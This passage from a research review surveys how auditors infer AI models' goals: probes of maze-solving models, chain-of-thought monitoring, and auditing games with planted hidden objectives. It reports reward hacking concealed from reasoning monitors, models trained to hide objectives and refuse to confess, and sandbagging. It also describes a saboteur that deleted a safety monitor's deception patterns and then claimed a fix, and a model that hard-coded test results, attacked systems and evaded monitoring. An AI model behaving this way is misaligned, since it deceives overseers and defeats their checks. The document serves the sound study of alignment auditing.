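|---|---|---|
| What each square contains | 75% | 60% |
| The model's next move (25% by chance) | 41.5% | 66.5% |

The probes produced a blurry map that usually showed the model's own position and the target, but also marked neighboring squares and often missed walls. Even in the largest mazes, their top predictions for the model's position and the target were off by less than two squares on average. Before the model began to reason, one probe could predict its first five moves exactly in 7.3 percent of cases. Random guessing would succeed in about 0.1 percent of cases, but a fair baseline would be higher because agents often repeat the same move.

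Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's mistakes made sense given its own beliefs. They worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. This fits an agent that is trying to reach the target with a poor idea of where things are. But some mistakes would also look right on an inaccurate map unrelated to the model's beliefs, because two of the four possible moves often lead toward the target in an open maze. The 58 percent is therefore evidence for this explanation only to the extent that it exceeds the percentage such a map would give.

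The researchers also concluded that the model stores its map nonlinearly, because a linear probe identified only 39 percent of squares in 11-by-11 mazes, compared with 76 percent for a nonlinear one. The design of the probes may explain much of this gap. Each probe received the activations and the coordinates of one square, and had to predict what was there. A linear probe can only add a score based on the activations to a score based on the coordinates. It can't detect whether the two match, so it would fail to locate the target even if the activations encoded the target's coordinates linearly.

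Interventions gave weaker results than probes. The researchers copied in activations from a run where the target or the model was on a different square. The model's moves did not change when they replaced a single layer's activations at the positions where the probes had read the map. The moves changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers, either at the tokens that describe the maze or at the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the maze tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different maze, so it reveals little more than a behavioral test would. Arghal and colleagues say they have not yet established a causal link between the decoded maps and the model's behavior.

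These findings suggest that some information relevant to goals can be read from inside a model, but they are about beliefs and plans. The prompt specified which square to reach. An agent trying to avoid that square would also need to know where it was, so finding the target's location in the activations doesn't show whether the model's goal is to reach it or avoid it. The decoded plans are closer to evidence about goals, but they predict moves the researchers could also have observed.

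### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is output, so a model's goal can influence it like any other behavior. But the text also becomes input for what the model writes next, so it can be part of how the model reaches its answer. In the odd-number example, the written reasoning showed that the model chose an even number because of the grader, which the answer alone could only suggest.

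*CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describes using one language model to check another's reasoning for reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly. This can be far more effective than checking only actions and outputs. It worked even when the monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the monitored model, o3-mini.

Training can make this evidence less reliable. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. During the run, hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

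The problem grew during training, but someone counting suspicious words would have thought it had shrunk by more than half. A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would have caught 89 percent of all shortcuts at the start and 64 percent at the end. If the 26 percent rise is in the number of shortcuts, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned its shortcuts about equally often throughout training, so the pressure probably caused the drop. The model need not have intended to hide anything, since training would favor reasoning that earns more reward, whatever produced it.

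A model's reasoning can become misleading even if training doesn't target what it reveals. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that when training also penalized large changes from the original model, the model learned to hack while its reasoning still described an attempt to solve the problem. The penalty may have discouraged unusual reasoning without being strong enough to prevent the hacks.

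Models also differ in how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Cheng reports that, as of October 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark that measures the ability didn't exist yet. If a model can easily leave things out of its reasoning, the fact that it doesn't mention a motive is weaker evidence that it lacks that motive.

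Some models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. To study this unwritten reasoning, researchers would have to rely more on activations, and therefore on assumptions about what the activations represent.

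## How reliably do audits find a planted objective?

Audits often find a planted objective, but the success rate depends heavily on what the auditors can examine and how the researchers planted it. In the best-known test, three of four human teams found the objective, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internals and training data. Automated auditors without training data have found planted behaviors in about a fifth to almost nine tenths of attempts, depending on the model and the tools.

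### Testing a method on a known answer

Nobody can drill deep enough to check a seismic map of the Earth's mantle, so seismologists test the method that produced the map. The spike test described earlier does this with a single invented feature, and the standard checkerboard test does it with an invented pattern of blocks with fast and slow wave speeds. *Lithospheric delamination beneath the southern Puna plateau resolved by local earthquake tomography* (2019), a study of the rock beneath part of the Andes, calculated how long waves from each earthquake in its real dataset would take to cross such a pattern, then added random errors to these travel times before running the inference. Blurred or missing blocks in the result show what the real data can't resolve.

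These tests can make a method look better than it is. *A high-resolution discourse on seismic tomography* (2025) warns that analysts choose the invented pattern subjectively and usually leave out realistic noise and errors in the forward map. For example, one method in *Nonlinear regularization techniques for seismic tomography* (2008) builds maps from blocky pieces and favors maps that use few of them. It recovered a checkerboard very well because the pattern needed only 99 of 262,144 possible pieces. The method does worse if the checkerboard is shifted so that its squares don't line up with the pieces.

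In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a certain objective, and another group, which doesn't know the objective, tries to find it. When an ordinary audit finds nothing, the model could be harmless or the method could be weak. In the game, the objective is known to be there, so the result shows whether the method works for objectives of that kind.

### A model trained to please reward models

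In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku to please reward models, which score answers during RLHF. They first trained it on documents describing 52 fictional errors in reward models. According to the documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where it ruins the dish, and penalize health advice that tells people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and not to reveal its objective when questioned.

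If this model puts chocolate in a salad dressing, several goals could explain why. The model may have learned 47 separate habits, or it may be acting out whatever the documents describe. It may want to please reward models, or it may want to please anyone who judges its work. To separate these explanations, Marks and colleagues left 5 errors out of the training that rewarded the model for exploiting errors, and told it about new errors at run time. The table shows which errors each goal would lead the model to exploit.

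| Possible goal | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors | New error of a reward model | New preference of another judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow 47 separate habits | yes | no | no | no |
| Act out the documents | yes | yes | no | no |
| Please reward models | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Please any judge | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The model also exploited the held-out errors, which is evidence against the explanation that it had learned separate habits. But it had read about those errors, so it might still have been imitating the behavior described in the documents. The run-time test addresses this possibility. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes a test in which the model reads several news articles, one of which mentions a preference, such as a liking for bullet points. The model then answers a question about a different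 article. The preference belongs either to a reward model or to another judge, such as an academic reviewer. During training, the Haiku model's tendency to favor the reward model's preference over other judges' grew by 11 percentage points. The effect is modest, but it supports the explanation that the model has the goal of pleasing reward models.

The replication trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to exploit 46 of the errors. In the run-time test, the model favored reward models so slightly that the difference could be due to chance. Training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers made it exploit the held-out errors more often. Training only on the high-scoring answers made it exploit them less often than it had after just reading the documents, possibly because some of those answers contained no exploit of a held-out error where one was possible, and the model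 learned to do the same. Both methods increased exploitation of the trained errors, so an auditor who tested only those could easily conclude that the two versions had the same goal.

### What the training data added

Four teams investigated the Haiku model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which had only black-box access (it could send the model inputs and read its outputs), did not find it.

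Training data can reveal what a model's odd habits have in common. An auditor who notices the model mentioning chocolate in strange places can search the data for chocolate, find a document about reward models' errors, and learn of dozens of other errors to test for. Without the data, the auditor has to guess what links the habits. The documents work like a better prior, since they add no new observations of the model's behavior.

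The comparison between teams doesn't show how much of the difference came from the data, because the fourth team also lacked access to the model's internals. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) provides more specific evidence. Anthropic had AI agents play the same game, and a single agent found the objective in 13 percent of runs, often fixating on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. Interpretability tools were key to winning, as was semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by their meaning.

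Four independent attempts, each with a 13 percent chance of success, would include at least one success 43 percent of the time. Pooling many agents therefore helped no more than a few extra independent attempts would have if someone could always recognize the right answer among them. Either the agents tended to fail for the same reasons, or the pooling step sometimes failed to select a correct finding.

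The interpretability evidence also depended partly on the data, since Marks and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder trained on the planted documents. Sheshadri and colleagues used a standard autoencoder for the Llama model. They still found a feature that was active when the model exploited errors, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical text. They knew what they were looking for and aren't sure the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't know.

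Black-box methods gave weaker clues. In one method, the model continues a text in which a narrator describes an assistant's strange behavior and begins to explain the cause. The Haiku model's continuations revealed information about reward-model errors 11.4 percent of the time. The rate was 1.2 percent when the model instead wrote the user's next message. Even that low rate could be useful, because 100 samples would have a 70 percent chance of including at least one clue. But both rates were close to zero for the Llama model, so a method that works on one model may fail on another with nearly the same planted objective.

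Training data may also be less helpful in a real audit. Marks and colleagues planted the objective with documents that describe the errors. A model that learned to please graders from ordinary feedback might have no such documents in its data, only many questions, answers and scores. Auditors would have to work out what the scores rewarded and what the model learned from them, and both are inverse problems too. Anthropic also notes that it developed its agents on the same game it used to test them, so the success rates may not be representative.

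### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, which compares auditing tools on a wider range of models. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior using either documents that describe it or example conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, one more effective than the other, which gave four versions of each behavior.

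The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set its instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an extra tool. At the end of each audit, it submitted ten guesses, and another AI system judged whether any matched the planted behavior. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 for every model.

Three of the tools get the model to write something other than a normal answer. Text completion has the model continue raw text, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling has it continue an answer whose first words the auditor wrote. Each tool also had an assisted version, in which another language model generated and ran many varied prompts.

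| Tools available to the agent | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues reported a chat-only rate of about 37 percent when they announced the benchmark in March 2026. All these rates are generous in that wrong guesses aren't penalized. An audit counts as a success if the right behavior is anywhere on a list of ten guesses, even if the agent hadn't settled on it.

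Success rates varied widely between models. Assisted text completion found 87 percent of the behaviors in models that were trained on documents to plant the behavior and then given the less effective training against confessing. But in models trained on example conversations and given the more effective training against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than about 2 percentage points, and the average success rate across tools was only 22 percent. Text completion probably suits the first group because the planted documents are also raw text. An auditor who had tested the tool only on that group would be far too confident in it.

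The five interpretability tools had mixed results. When the objective was planted with documents and the model had the less effective training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 percent. On models with the more effective training, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points.

Interpretability tools were most useful when they revealed a topic the agent would otherwise have missed. One planted behavior was skepticism toward AI regulation, which the model showed only when discussing specific laws. For one version of this model, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance. With an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, it succeeded in 14 runs. It succeeded in 15 runs with assisted text completion and 15 with assisted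 prefilling, neither of which uses the model's internals.

### When the auditor misses the evidence

A tool can produce the right clue without leading the agent to the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

Agents often underuse their tools. In two thirds of the runs where unassisted text completion was available, the agent never tried it. The assisted version worked better partly because it ran many prompts that the agent didn't have to think of.

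A tool can also distract an agent from a strategy that would have worked. With chat alone, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. With Petri's summaries, that fell to 37 because the agent spent its time following up Petri's suggestions. The same summaries increased the number of runs in which it detected excessive deference to users from 17 to 41. Steering toward honesty created false leads because steered models often confessed to misconduct they don't engage in.

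Finally, an agent may see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One planted behavior was to become much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. Another model cheats on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming contests in this model, but agents followed up with general questions about puzzles and code.

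These failures differ from the ambiguity the theorems describe, because the evidence favored the right answer and a more capable agent could have found it without new data.

Some audits may also fail because the model barely shows its planted behavior. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 AuditBench models based on a smaller network, Qwen3-14B. Only 7 showed their planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and much more often than the original Qwen3-14B did. The success rates above come from the Llama models, which all showed their planted behaviors more strongly than the original Llama did.

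### Telling saboteurs from harmless models

Every AuditBench model has a planted behavior, so the benchmark can't show how often auditors would accuse a harmless one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work, and trained three copies to sabotage that work without training them to hide it. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It deleted the patterns the monitor used to detect deception, then reported that the service was fixed. The test also included two benign models, the starting version and a copy trained on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act.

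An automated auditor used about 700 starting instructions to generate about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher then had two hours to review the results and correctly classified all five models as saboteurs or benign. The researcher put the probability that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model.

The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but combining thousands of results obscured them. If 1 percent of conversations score 10 for misbehavior instead of 3, for example, the average rises by only 0.07. The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made it harder to distinguish them from the saboteurs by average score. The human researcher found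 the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

With so few models, the true error rates could still be high. A method that catches only 37 percent of such saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5 percent of the time, and one that wrongly flags 78 percent of benign models would clear two out of two about as often. The saboteurs were also easy to catch in some ways, since they sometimes sabotaged work unrelated to Anthropic and sometimes stated their intentions in their private reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues expect models to be much harder to catch if they underperform in ways that look like honest mistakes, or if they behave well when they recognize an audit.

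Auditors can make many false accusations when someone deliberately tries to provoke them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors had to distinguish models that hid their abilities from harmless decoys with odd habits. At first, they classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three benign ones.

### Objectives that nobody planted

Researchers plant an objective by training a model briefly on a narrow topic, which may leave unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small, interpretable part of the model's internal representations, so a problem that emerges more diffusely may be harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a good test model should also keep its general abilities, and lists five properties that researchers could measure, including whether the model's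 reasoning and activations still look natural. By its count, Marks and colleagues reported only one of the five, how often the model showed the planted behavior.

Kane and colleagues offer some evidence about behaviors that arose without anyone planting them. Their method trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior but updates only a small share of its parameters. A model that already has a hidden form of the behavior should learn to show it faster than one that doesn't. They first tested the method on five pairs of models. In each pair, one model misbehaved only when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers. Ten prompting techniques failed to tell the paired models apart, but the new method succeeded for all five pairs.

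They then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. After they trained only 5 percent of its adjustable parameters, the model showed this behavior 64 percent as strongly as after full training. For two behaviors that an earlier search had not found in the model, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0 percent. Because the method measures how a model responds to training rather than what it answers, it can distinguish models that look alike in conversation. However, auditors have to guess the behavior in advance, the method doesn't reveal what triggers the behavior, and nobody has measured the method's error rates.

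Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary training in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. Kane and colleagues cite this work as evidence that audits can miss misaligned behavior.

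A correct audit may identify what a model does without explaining why. One of the three saboteurs was also trained on documents in which Claude decides to sabotage Anthropic after seeing serious safety violations. The other two learned only from examples of sabotage. If the first model wants to stop the violations, it might cooperate once it believes they have ended, while a model that simply had a habit of breaking Anthropic's code would not. The researcher only had to decide which models were saboteurs, and reached the same verdict on all three.

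AuditBench has the same limitation. An agent succeeds if it reports that a model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, whether the model wants to please its developers, hopes to avoid retraining, or is copying its training examples. The tests with held-out and new errors help separate such explanations, but their designers already knew the objective.

OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking leaves the same question open because it covers both models that want a grader's approval for its own sake and models that use that approval to protect some other objective. Qi and colleagues think their model wants reward only within the current task, and they found no evidence of self-preservation or of attempts to gain reward beyond that task. This is evidence against a hidden long-term aim only to the extent that a model with such an aim would have shown it in their tests.
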